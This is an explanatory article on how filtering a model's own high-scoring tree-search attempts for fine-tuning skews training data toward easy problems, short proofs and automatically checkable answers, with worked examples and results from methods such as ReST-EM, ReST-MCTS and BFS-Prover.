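# Selection bias when models are fine-tuned on high-reward samples from tree search

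## How search results become training data

A language model can supply its own training examples. Developers give it problems whose answers they already know, let it attempt each one many times, keep the attempts that score well, and fine-tune the model (continue its training) on them. This costs far less than paying people to write solutions, and it often makes models better at mathematics and programming. But attempts at problems the model already solves reliably pass far more often than attempts at hard ones, and some attempts pass because they reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Statisticians call this selection bias, which means that the rule for choosing a sample makes it differ from the population it came from.

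### The loop

The *policy* is the language model that proposes solution steps and that developers later fine-tune. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, from the question to a final answer or a finished proof. A *state* is a partial solution, such as the question plus the first two steps. The *checker* automatically decides whether an attempt counts as correct. In mathematics, it is usually a program that compares the final answer with a stored *reference answer*. In programming, it is a set of tests, and in formal theorem proving, it is a proof assistant such as Lean, which verifies every step. Where none of these exists, a second language model can serve as the checker.

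At the start of each round, the policy either writes several independent attempts at each problem or builds a tree of partial solutions, branching where more than one next step looks possible. The checker scores the finished trajectories, a filter discards the low-scoring ones, and the developers fine-tune the policy on the rest, the *kept set*. The improved policy then attempts the problems again.

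An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out gets the full reward. A *process reward* scores each step. Tree search also needs scores for unfinished solutions to choose which branch to extend. The *value* of a state is usually an estimate of how likely that state is to lead to a correct answer. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) computes it as the share of correct answers among all the finished attempts that branch off from the state. If five attempts continue one partial solution and three end in the right answer, its value is 3/5. Other systems train a separate value model to predict the value from the text.

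### From STaR to expert iteration

Early versions of the loop had no tree. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning once for each training question. They kept the reasoning whenever the answer was right, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the new model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the resulting model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model thirty times larger that others had fine-tuned to answer directly. The loop's basic limit is that failed problems supply no training signal, so improvement stops once the model solves nothing new. To get around this, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues showed the model the correct answer as a hint and had it reason towards that answer.

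Rejection sampling fine-tuning, which Yuan and colleagues described in 2023, draws many attempts per problem and trains once on the correct ones. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) repeated this process over multiple rounds and called the method ReST-EM. They drew 32 attempts for each competition problem in the MATH dataset and 64 for each programming problem in APPS. A checker gave each attempt a reward of 0 or 1. They kept at most ten correct attempts per problem so that easy problems would not fill the dataset, and they restarted from the base model every round to limit overfitting.

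The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between estimating a target distribution and fitting a model to it. For a problem *x* and an attempt *y*, the target is

$$q(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\, p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the current policy and *r* the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is simply the policy's own distribution with the wrong attempts deleted and the remainder scaled up. Fine-tuning therefore strengthens solutions that the policy already produces some of the time. A problem whose samples all fail has no target at all. Singh and colleagues had at least one correct solution for about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH training problems, a *coverage* of roughly two thirds.

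Repeated rounds helped on MATH, where accuracy reached 41.9% in the third round, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and a second round lowered the test score. Singh and colleagues suspected that the model had overfit to the APPS training set, which is about a third the size of MATH's.

Using search instead of plain sampling brings the loop closer to the method it derives from, expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues introduced in 2017 for board games. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes expert iteration as alternating between a planning "expert", which improves decisions at individual states, and an "apprentice", which generalises those improvements. In this general form, every searched state yields a training target, which is the search's improved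 choice of next move. Language-model versions mostly train on successful paths only, and this introduces the selection. From here on, "expert iteration" means repeatedly searching with the current model and training on the solutions it finds.

### Two ways to search a tree

In a small example problem, two numbers *a* and *b* have sum 5 and product 7, and the task is to find the sum of their squares. This question is the root of the tree, which has two branches. Branch A squares the sum, which gives *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*² = 25. One continuation of A subtracts 2*ab* = 14 and reaches the correct answer, 11. Another subtracts only *ab* = 7 and reaches 18. Branch B substitutes *a* = 5 − *b* into the product, which leads to a quadratic equation with no real solutions, where an attempt can easily stall.

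Monte Carlo tree search grows such a tree through a repeated cycle of four stages, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, set out in a survey. The first is selection. Starting from the root, the search moves at each state *s* to the step *a* with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the estimated reward from taking step *a* in state *s*, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to *s*, *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of times the search has taken *a* from *s*, and *c* is a constant that weights exploration. During expansion, the policy generates new steps from the state that selection reached. Simulation then continues from there until it reaches an outcome. Finally, backpropagation updates the counts and reward estimates of every state on the path back to the root.

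Suppose the search has visited A three times, reaching 11 twice, and B once without success. With *c* = 1 and the average reward as the estimate, A scores 0.67 + 0.68 = 1.35 and B scores 0 + 1.18 = 1.18, so the next visit goes to A. If that visit ends in 18, A's score falls to 1.13. B's score rises to 1.27 because its square-root term grows while the search visits A, so the search visits B next.

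Best-first search works from a priority queue, a list of unexpanded states in order of score, and always expands the state at the top. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, use it to find proofs in Lean. Their score for a state *L* steps from the root is

$$\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \log p(a_t \mid s_t)}{L^{\alpha}},$$

the summed log-probability that the policy assigns to the steps taken so far, divided by a power of the path's length. In the small tree, let the policy give A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, and let A's two continuations have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. With α = 0 those continuations score −1.20 and −1.43, both ahead of B at −1.61. The checker accepts 11 and the search ends before anything happens on branch B.

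Other researchers had objected that best-first search overlooks valid but improbable paths and penalises long proofs, since each further step lowers the sum. Raising α reduces the length penalty. Xin and colleagues nevertheless set α to 0 to avoid building in a preference of their own, so the search that collected the policy's training data still penalised long proofs. They relied on sampling at scale instead, and their prover solved 72.95% of the miniF2F test set of formalised competition problems, a record when they published.

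### One round of ReST-MCTS

In *ReST-MCTS*, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024) used the same search tree to produce training data for both the policy and a value model. The search can't start without a value model, so they first had to train an initial one. For mathematics, they grew simple trees over the MATH training problems and compared the answers at the leaves with the reference answers. For science, they took 11,554 questions with correct solutions and had a weak model add steps, which they treated as wrong. The initial value model's scores were within 0.1 of the target on 69.3% of test states.

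That model then guides a variant of Monte Carlo tree search. The model gives each partial solution a value between 0 and 1 that rises with correct steps and approaches 1 near the answer. In one worked example, a calculation error lowers the value from 0.67 to 0.50. Selection uses this value as the reward estimate. Simulation runs only a few steps ahead along the most promising continuation, which takes less computation than finishing every attempt. Before each expansion, the policy also checks whether the solution has already reached a conclusion, and if it has, the search does not expand that branch.

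When the search ends, the pipeline prunes every branch without a final answer. It then compares each remaining answer with the reference answer, either by matching text or by asking GPT-4 whether the two agree. The trajectories whose answers match become fine-tuning data for the policy.

The value model trains on the tree's nodes. A step counts as correct if at least one path through it in the pruned tree reaches the right answer, and its target value also depends on how many steps remain. Nobody has to label steps by hand, but these process rewards rely on the same final-answer check as the policy's data, so steps on a path that reaches the right answer by luck also count as correct. The targets come only from nodes on or next to a successful path, so a problem that the search never solves adds no training data for either model.

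Zhang and colleagues ran the pipeline for two rounds on problems from the training portions of MATH and two other mathematics datasets. They compared it with ReST-EM and with Self-Rewarding, a method in which the policy grades its own attempts. The table gives percentage accuracy before training and after each round. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and C-Eval Hard is the difficult part of a Chinese examination benchmark.

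| Model | Method | MATH | GPQA Diamond | C-Eval Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | ReST-EM | 20.76 → 30.84 → 33.52 | 27.27 → 26.77 → 25.25 | 26.32 → 21.05 → 21.71 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Self-Rewarding | 20.76 → 30.34 → 33.89 | 27.27 → 26.26 → 26.26 | 26.32 → 25.66 → 23.03 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | ReST-MCTS | 20.76 → 31.42 → 34.28 | 27.27 → 24.24 → 27.78 | 26.32 → 26.97 → 25.00 |
| Mistral-7B | ReST-EM | 29.34 → 23.84 → 23.86 | 27.78 → 26.26 → 26.26 | 9.87 → 20.39 → 22.37 |
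| Mistral-7B | Self-Rewarding | 29.34 → 25.70 → 23.90 | 27.78 → 27.78 → 26.77 | 9.87 → 19.74 → 25.00 |
| Mistral-7B | ReST-MCTS | 29.34 → 31.06 → 24.40 | 27.78 → 26.26 → 28.79 | 9.87 → 17.11 → 26.32 |
| SciGLM-6B | ReST-EM | 25.18 → 22.72 → 25.86 | 23.74 → 24.75 → 25.25 | 51.97 → 51.32 → 48.68 |
| SciGLM-6B | Self-Rewarding | 25.18 → 22.50 → 23.86 | 23.74 → 26.26 → 28.79 | 51.97 → 47.37 → 48.03 |
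| SciGLM-6B | ReST-MCTS | 25.18 → 24.86 → 23.90 | 23.74 → 25.25 → 31.82 | 51.97 → 51.32 → 51.97 |

After two rounds, ReST-MCTS has the highest average score across the three benchmarks on every model, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it improves continuously. (One printed average is wrong: the paper gives 17.22 for ReST-EM's first round on LLaMA-3, but the three scores in that row average 26.22.) The scores on individual benchmarks support a weaker claim. On MATH, the benchmark closest to the training problems, only LLaMA-3 improves in both rounds, and there the three methods finish within a point of each other. Mistral's MATH score under ReST-MCTS rises to 31.06 and then drops to 24.40, about five points below its starting score. SciGLM also ends below its starting score, and two points behind ReST-EM.

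Much of the averages comes from the other two benchmarks, which are weak evidence here. Both offer four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%, and neither LLaMA-3 nor Mistral scores more than four points above that in the table. Mistral's rise on C-Eval Hard, from 9.87 to 26.32, takes it from well below chance to about chance, which looks more like learning the expected answer format than learning the subject.

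The version of ReST-EM in this comparison also differs from the original. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each round's model from the previous one, whereas Singh and colleagues restarted from the base model each round and found that this transferred much better to a second programming benchmark. The case for the value model is stronger at test time. After further rounds of training, using it to choose among answers to MATH problems gave 48.5% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for taking the most common answer.

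### What to keep

Every builder of such a pipeline has to choose a filter rule, and the published systems differ:

- Keep all correct trajectories. ReST-MCTS does this with whatever correct solutions its search returns.
- Keep the best few per problem. ReST-EM stops at ten. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) takes the single highest-scoring attempt for each prompt, and STaR's one attempt per question has a similar effect.
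- Keep everything above one global score. The original ReST, by Gulcehre and colleagues in 2023, applies a threshold to all problems together and raises it in successive passes. As Singh and colleagues point out, this matters only when scores are graded, because with rewards of 0 and 1 every threshold in between selects the same attempts.
- Keep single states. BFS-Prover stores each proof state on a successful path together with the step taken from it, so a proof of 17 steps supplies 17 training examples.

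The rule for selecting trajectories strongly affects how much weight each problem gets in the training data. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at each of two problems, solving the easy one 30 times and the hard one twice. Keeping every correct trajectory gives the easy problem fifteen times the weight of the hard one. Capping the number kept at ten per problem reduces that to five times, and keeping one per problem makes the weights equal. A global threshold on graded scores could remove the hard problem if both of its solutions score low. Keeping the highest-scoring attempt at each problem retains every problem, but it includes wrong attempts at problems the model never solved.

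### Tree search in training in 2025 and 2026

Building fine-tuning datasets remains one of the main uses of tree search. In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Monte Carlo tree search to generate solutions, verified step by step, for training small models. Over four rounds on 747,000 problems, they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH from 58.8% to 90.0%, though their system also searches at test time, so the gain is not due to the training data alone. The approach also suits formal theorem proving, because the proof assistant Lean rejects an invalid step immediately.

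A second line of work uses tree search during reinforcement learning, where failed attempts also shape the policy by making their steps less likely. Most such training still samples independent attempts. One reason, found by Hou and colleagues, is that standard Monte Carlo tree search solved fewer problems than independent sampling for the same number of generated tokens. Their alternative starts new branches at the words where the policy is least certain. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it averaged 44.5% over six mathematics and programming benchmarks, against 41.6% for training on independent samples. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, kept Monte Carlo tree search but limited computation by using it only on problems that the current policy usually fails. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than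 a longer run of ordinary training.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a newer survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that by 2026 researchers had used search-generated training data in medicine, chemistry, safety training and models that handle images. But it advises that tree search works best when the final result can be checked reliably, as with numerical answers and unit tests.

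## Why keeping the highest scores favours easy problems

A filter can treat every attempt alike and still tilt the training data towards easy problems. Let *p* be a problem's *success rate*, the probability that one attempt by the current policy solves it soundly, and let the policy make *k* independent attempts. If the checker makes no mistakes, the expected number of kept attempts is *kp*. The filter keeps nothing only when all *k* attempts fail, so the chance that the problem enters the training data at all is

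$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The average of this quantity over all problems is the expected coverage.

Suppose a dataset contains three bands of 100 problems each, with success rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01, and the policy attempts every problem eight times. Ignoring false positives, the filter produces this:

| Success rate | Attempts made | Attempts kept | Share of kept set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 800 | 720 | 74% | about 100% |
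| 0.3 | 800 | 240 | 25% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 800 | 8 | 1% | 8% |

Hard problems make up a third of the problem set but less than 1% of the training examples. If every kept attempt counts equally in fine-tuning, the model trains on 90 solutions to easy problems for each solution to a hard one.

More sampling doesn't change that ratio. Ten times as many attempts would yield 7,200, 2,400 and 80 kept solutions, the same shares as before. Coverage of the hard band improves slowly, reaching 55% with 80 attempts per problem. Matching the 94% that the middle band reaches with 8 attempts would take 284.

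Another way to see the shift is to compare averages. The mean success rate over the 300 problems is 0.40, but over the kept attempts it is 0.74. In general, the second average is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = \mathbb{E}[p] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathbb{E}[p]},$$

so the shift grows with the spread of difficulty and disappears only when all problems are equally hard.

The target distribution behind ReST-EM gives every problem equal weight by rescaling the correct attempts at each problem separately. A problem with a success rate of 0.01 therefore counts as much as one with 0.9. Pooling all the correct samples skips that rescaling, so each problem's weight in training is proportional to its success rate, *p*. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute the skew they found in a widely used mathematics dataset to the same mechanism. The dataset's builders drew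 the same number of responses to every question, and responses to hard questions are less often correct.

### The same arithmetic on real problems

A recent experiment closely resembles the three-band example. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, attempt each of 100 synthetic counting problems 192 times. Based on how often the model had solved them in eight earlier tries, 33 of the problems were easy, 33 medium and 34 hard. Removing wrong answers and exact duplicates left 7,961 attempts, of which only 595 (7.5%) solved hard problems. The average hard problem supplied about 18 training examples, and the average easy or medium problem about 112. The remaining attempts covered 95 of the 100 problems, so heavy sampling had almost closed the coverage gap but left the mix skewed towards easier problems.

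Fine-tuning on filtered samples did not help with hard problems. The base model solved 29.0% of the hard test problems, and the models that Chaudhry fine-tuned on various kept sets averaged between 23.3% and 29.7%. A reinforcement learning method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) reached 58.0% after training on the same mixed set of problems. GRPO compares attempts in groups of eight at the same problem, so a group in which all succeed or all fail has no effect on the model. In the three-band example, 57% of easy groups, 94% of medium groups and 8% of hard groups would contain both successes and failures. Easy problems therefore no longer dominate, though very hard ones remain scarce.

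The comparison doesn't show that the skew caused GRPO's lead, because GRPO also learns from failed attempts and draws new samples from the updated model at every step. When Chaudhry let the fine-tuning method resample over three rounds on problems that the base model sometimes solved, it closed about 30% of the gap in overall accuracy.

In practice, success rates vary widely between problems. In *OpenMathInstruct-1*, Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024) had the open model Mixtral write 224 solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems. They obtained 177,000 distinct correct solutions, which implies an average success rate of at least 10.5%. If every problem had had that rate, 224 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Instead, correct solutions were concentrated on some problems, and only 80.1% of problems received at least one. Another 224 attempts per problem, with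 prompts tailored to each branch of mathematics, raised that share only to 85.1%.

A success rate also depends on the model and on how developers sample from it. Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a model trained specifically for mathematics, solved 90% of a 500-problem MATH test set at least once with just over 100 attempts per problem. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) collected 32,737 problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had solved at most once in four tries. Eight ordinary attempts at each solved 23.75% of them at least once, which is what a uniform success rate of 3.3% per attempt would give. Injecting random embeddings (vectors of the kind the model uses to represent text) to make the attempts more varied raised this to 49.68%, equivalent to a uniform rate of 8.2%.

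### What tree search changes

A tree search can return to a promising partial solution and continue from there, while independent attempts always start from the beginning. This helps most on hard problems. Suppose a problem's success rate is 1% because the policy finds the key first step only 2% of the time and then finishes correctly half the time. A search proposes eight first steps. If the key step is among them, the search selects it and samples eight continuations from it.

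The search finds the key step with probability 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, and eight continuations from it almost always include a correct one. Coverage of the hard band therefore rises from 8% to 15%, while the search generates roughly as much text as eight complete attempts. The number of kept attempts rises much faster, from 8 to about 60, because each solved problem now yields an average of four correct solutions, all with the same first step. Counting only training examples would overstate the gain, because their number grows more than sevenfold while the number of hard problems solved does not quite double.

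This example favours search because it assumes that the value model always recognises the key step. Measured gains are smaller and take more computation. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared several search methods with independent sampling on 500 MATH problems. When a verifier (a model that scores solutions) picked the best of several independent samples, the answer was right 35.2% of the time. Best-first search got 38.2% right with 2.7 times as many generated tokens. Monte Carlo tree search got 37.4% right with 24 times as many, hardly better than the 37.2% from a score-weighted vote among the independent samples. These figures measure the accuracy of the final chosen answer, so they are only indirect evidence of coverage.

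Wang and colleagues found that best-first search used similar amounts of computation at every level of difficulty on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Much of that computation was repetitive. When a policy generates several possible next steps, it often writes the same step in different ways, such as "3+4=7" and "4+3=7", and an ordinary search expands both as separate states. In a sample of 1,000 branching points, redundancy grew linearly with the number of steps requested.

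Wang and colleagues then merged states that meant the same thing. On GSM8K, this cut the tokens generated by best-first search from 2,470 per problem to 880, and accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4% to 83.6%. On the MATH problems, it cut the tokens generated by Monte Carlo tree search from 59,000 to 20,300 with no loss of accuracy. By this measure, roughly two thirds of the generated text was redundant.

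If a pipeline keeps every correct solution in a tree, a problem with one productive branch can add a dozen versions of the same argument to the training data. Removing exact duplicates, as Chaudhry did, doesn't catch reworded versions. BFS-Prover avoids this repetition by returning the first proof it finds and removing the theorem from the list of open problems, so each theorem enters the training data with at most one proof.

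### Cutting within each problem or across all of them

A per-problem cut ranks or limits the attempts at each problem separately. In the three-band example, keeping one correct attempt per problem leaves about 100 easy, 94 medium and 8 hard solutions. The hard band's share rises from 1% to 4%, still far below its one-third share of the original problems. The cut can give equal weight to the problems that the policy solved at least once, but it can't add solutions to the other 92 hard problems.

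Toshniwal and colleagues measured the effect of this rebalancing. They drew two samples of 64,000 solutions from a much larger pool for MATH. They picked the first at random from the whole pool, which preserved its skew. For the second, they cycled through the problems, taking one unused solution from each until they had enough, about nine per problem. They did the same for GSM8K and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on each version. Cycling through the problems gave 37.0% accuracy on held-out MATH problems, compared with 35.0% for random picking, and 75.3% on GSM8K, compared with 74.3%.

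The larger gain on MATH fits the explanation, since its problems vary more in difficulty. But each validation set had only 1,000 problems, and a two-point gap between single training runs could be partly due to chance.

With rewards of 0 and 1, a global cut keeps every correct attempt, so the split stays at 74%, 25% and 1%. Graded scores can skew the selection further towards easy problems. If correct solutions to easier problems consistently score higher, the top 484 of the 968 correct attempts all come from the easy band.

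Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, give a technical reason to avoid global ranking when the score comes from a reward model trained on human preferences. Such a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. For a prompt *x* with a preferred response *y*₁ and a rejected response *y*₂, training fits the probability of that preference as

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

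where *r* is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Adding the same constant to every response to one prompt changes nothing in this formula, so the training data does not determine how high a prompt's rewards sit overall. A global threshold nevertheless selects on that level, and can reject the best response to one prompt while accepting a mediocre response to another. Ranking within a prompt cancels the constant. When Dong and colleagues deliberately added random offsets to the rewards of about a fifth of the prompts, training with per-prompt ranking still worked well.

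They do see a case for the global version, which needs only one response per prompt and uses samples more efficiently. They consider it suitable where scores are comparable across prompts. A proof assistant's verdicts are comparable in this way, but because they are only yes or no, they can't rank the responses that pass. Published accounts often don't explain such choices. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), details such as which prompts to use in rejection sampling "are not well documented in the literature".

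### Why high-value states are easy states

Some pipelines filter individual states by value, a score that itself favours easy problems. A state's value usually estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer from that state, so the value of the question alone estimates the success rate *p*. Keeping high-value states therefore means keeping states from which the current policy would probably succeed anyway.

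In the example of the key first step, the question has a value of 0.01 and the state after the key step has a value of 0.5. An easy problem with a success rate of 0.9 has a value of 0.9 before the policy has written anything. A threshold of 0.6 keeps the easy problem's opening state and discards the hard problem's state after the key step. Filtering by value alone leaves out the increase from 0.01 to 0.5, which measures how much the key step contributed.

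Value estimates are also noisy. With five continuations, the standard error is about 0.22 when the true value is 0.5 and 0.13 when it is 0.9. Trained verifiers have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues scored ten correct solutions per problem and found that the scores varied more on harder problems, partly because of differences in style and phrasing. A strict cutoff can therefore discard a correct solution to a hard problem because of its wording.

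ReST-MCTS uses a different kind of value, which measures progress through a solution. For a solution of *K* steps, Zhang and colleagues start with $v_0=0$ and update the value after each step *k*:

$$v_k=\max(v_{k-1}+w_k,\,0),\qquad w_k=\frac{1-v_{k-1}}{m_k+1}\,(1-2r_k).$$

Here $m_k$ is the number of steps still needed to reach the correct answer. When the pipeline labels its training data, $r_k$ is 0 for a correct step and 1 for a wrong one. A correct step adds a fraction of the remaining distance to 1, and a wrong step subtracts a fraction of that distance.

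If every step is correct, then $r_k=0$ and $m_k=K-k$. The first step adds 1/*K*. Suppose the value after *k* − 1 steps is (*k* − 1)/*K*. The next step then adds

$$w_k=\frac{1-\frac{k-1}{K}}{K-k+1}=\frac{1}{K},$$

which brings the value to *k*/*K*. By induction this holds at every step, so the value of a partial solution without errors is the fraction of the solution that is complete. A wrong step leaves the remaining distance unchanged. In a three-step solution, a mistake at the last step gives *w* = −(1/3)/2 = −1/6 and lowers the value from 0.67 to 0.50, the fall in Zhang and colleagues' worked example.

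Suppose a pipeline keeps only states with a value of at least 0.5. A two-step solution has states at 0.5 and 1, and both are kept. A ten-step solution has states at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, so the cutoff removes the first four. The policy would then get no training on the opening of the longer solution, where the approach is often chosen. These values don't depend on the success rate, so a short solution to a very hard problem gets the same values as an equally short solution to an easy one. The cutoff therefore favours short solutions and late states, and it favours easy problems only insofar as they take fewer steps.

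ReST-MCTS selects the policy's training data by final answer, so the two-step and ten-step solutions would both pass in full. The values still influence which trajectories the search finds. The search returns a partial solution as finished once its value reaches 0.9. With a perfectly accurate value model, a flawless ten-step solution reaches that value after nine steps.

### The penalty on long proofs

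Best-first search favours short solutions even without a value model, because it ranks states by summed log-probability, which falls with each step. This effect has been known in theorem proving since at least 2020, when *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* described a search that tends to explore breadth first because deeper goals have more steps behind them. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) also notes that priority in such a search strictly decreases with depth.

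If the policy gives every correct step a probability of 0.8, the whole path has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%, for a five-step proof and 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%, for a fifteen-step proof. Independent sampling would find the longer proof about nine times less often. Best-first search also uses these probabilities to order its queue, so the longer proof may wait longer. The probabilities of all paths at one depth sum to at most 1, so at each depth at most three states can rank ahead of the end of the five-step path, compared with 28 for the fifteen-step path. The search may therefore have to expand hundreds of other states before it reaches the end of the longer proof, and a search with a fixed budget may stop before then. The system in the 2020 paper allowed 128 expansions per search.

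BFS-Prover's length-normalised score divides the summed log-probability of *L* steps by *L*^α. When every step has the same probability *q*, this simplifies to

$$L^{1-\alpha}\ln q,$$

and with *q* = 0.8 the two paths compare as follows:

| Path length | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | −1.12 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| 15 steps | −3.35 | −0.86 | −0.22 |

At α = 1 the score is the average log-probability per step, and the penalty on length disappears. The prover in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) uses this setting by default to reduce the bias against longer proofs. But averaging can reward padding. Adding five trivial steps, each with probability 0.99, to five steps with probability 0.8 raises the average from −0.22 to −0.12, although the proof may be no nearer to completion.

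Length normalisation leaves another bias of log-probabilities in place. The policy might choose one step 60% of the time but split that between three equivalent wordings at 20% each. Each wording then ranks below a different step that the policy chooses 30% of the time and always writes the same way. For this reason, the prover described in *Aristotle* (2025) samples steps and uses how often each one comes up, rather than the log-probabilities of text.

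Xin and colleagues left normalisation off while collecting training data but turned it on for testing. With α = 0.5, the finished prover solved 70.83% of the miniF2F test problems. Its slightly higher record score combines proofs from searches with α set to 0, 0.5 and 1, so it solved some problems only at particular settings.

The penalty didn't keep long proofs out of the training data. In the samples that Xin and colleagues show, the average proof grew from 10.2 steps in an earlier round to 16.7 in a later one. A better policy gives correct steps higher probabilities, which reduces the penalty. For example, fifteen steps at 0.95 each have a path probability of 46%, which is higher than that of five steps at 0.8. The pipeline also left out theorems that the model could already prove easily, and this alone would raise the average length of the remaining proofs. Since α stayed fixed during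 data collection, the results can't show how many more long proofs normalisation would have added.

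## Why problems without an automatic check drop out

A problem that a model solves easily is still useless to the training loop if its solutions can't be checked automatically. Current models reliably write out the standard proof that √2 is irrational, so their success rate on it is close to 1, but a program that compares final answers can't grade the proof because it has no final answer to compare. Factoring a large number is the opposite case, since finding the factors can take enormous effort but a single multiplication confirms them.

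The arithmetic of difficulty assumed a checker that accepts every sound attempt. If the checker wrongly rejects a fraction *f* of correct attempts, the expected number kept falls from *kp* to *kp*(1 − *f*), and the chance that a problem enters the training data becomes

$$1-\big(1-p(1-f)\big)^k.$$

When a problem has no checker, *f* is 1 and both quantities are zero for any *p* and *k*. Extra sampling slowly raises the coverage of hard problems, but not of problems without a checker.

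### Losses before and during the search

Problems first drop out when developers choose which ones to use. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that most mathematics benchmarks compare only final answers, which cannot work for proofs. For their own tests on olympiad-level mathematics, they used Omni-MATH-Rule, the subset of a larger benchmark suited to rule-based checking. Problems excluded this way don't appear in a pipeline's statistics. Singh and colleagues' coverage of two thirds, for example, refers to MATH problems that all came with a final answer, so a proof question left out beforehand doesn't count as a failure.

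Essays, advice and research plans drop out at the same point. Tasks with many valid answers are a borderline case. "Give a quadratic polynomial with a root at 3" has infinitely many correct answers, but a checker that compares responses with a stored *x*² − 9 rejects *x*² − 3*x*, which is also correct. A short program could accept both by checking that the polynomial equals 0 at *x* = 3, but somebody has to write it. Programming tasks mostly avoid this problem because tests check a program's behavior rather than its code.

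Proofs can be checked automatically if they are written in a formal language such as Lean, but the problem must first be translated into that language. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained two models to do this and applied them to 928,000 problems written in ordinary language. To count as valid, a translation had to compile with a placeholder for the proof and pass a language model's check that it preserved the original's assumptions and conditions. Both models produced a valid translation for 760,000 problems, and only one did for another 123,000. The remaining problems, about 45,000 or 5%, had no valid translation.

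The proof search removed far more statements. After eight rounds of expert iteration, Lin and colleagues had proofs for just over 800,000 of the 1.64 million translated statements. The unproved half probably includes both theorems that were too hard and statements that a faulty translation had made false, but the counts don't show how many there are of each.

Pruning unfinished branches, as ReST-MCTS does, causes a further loss of training data. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of BFS-Prover, which gives a reward of 1 to each step on a completed proof path and 0 to every other step. The system runs about ten million tree searches per round. A search that proves four of the five lemmas a theorem needs before exhausting its budget adds no more to the training data than a search that made no progress.

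### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Some correct attempts fail at the final comparison. If the reference answer is 1/2 and the attempt ends in 0.5, a checker that compares text marks it wrong, which is called a *false rejection*. Practical checkers convert common notations before comparing, but they differ widely in how many they recognise. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites.

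The survey also collects false rejection rates for different kinds of checker:

| Checker | Tested on | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Mathematics | 7–14% |
| Rules | General science | 42–65% |
| Rules | MATH-500 | 10.4% |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Correct answers mixed with deliberately corrupted ones | 39.2% |
| Checker without a reference answer | Easiest quarter of problems | 0.6% |
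| Checker without a reference answer | Hardest quarter of problems | 49.0% |

In *TinyV* (2025), language models re-examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong and judged 38.5% of them to be correct. This often-quoted higher figure is a share of the rejected responses, not of the correct ones. It would correspond to a false rejection rate of 28% if the checker had accepted half of all responses, or 9% if it had accepted 80%. The most common causes of false rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation.

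The rates in the table appear to rise with the complexity of the answer, although none of the comparisons varies complexity alone. Rules reject roughly five times as many correct answers in general science as in mathematics, probably because more of the answers contain units or phrases. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the source of those two rows, also reports that rule-based checkers wrongly reject more answers as the policy gets stronger.

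The last two rows connect checking with difficulty. A checker with those rates, applied to the earlier three-band example, would keep about 716 of the 720 correct attempts at easy problems but only 4 of the 8 at hard ones, raising the ratio of easy to hard from 90:1 to about 175:1. A pipeline with reliable reference answers does not need this checker, but one that extends to problems without them may.

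Even a moderate false rejection rate changes the mix of samples kept. Suppose there are 100 problems whose answers are whole numbers and 100 whose answers are algebraic expressions. The policy solves each problem half the time and makes eight attempts at each, which gives 400 correct attempts of each type. If the checker accepts every correct number but rejects 20% of the correct expressions, it keeps 400 numbers and 320 expressions. The expressions' share falls from 50% to 44%.

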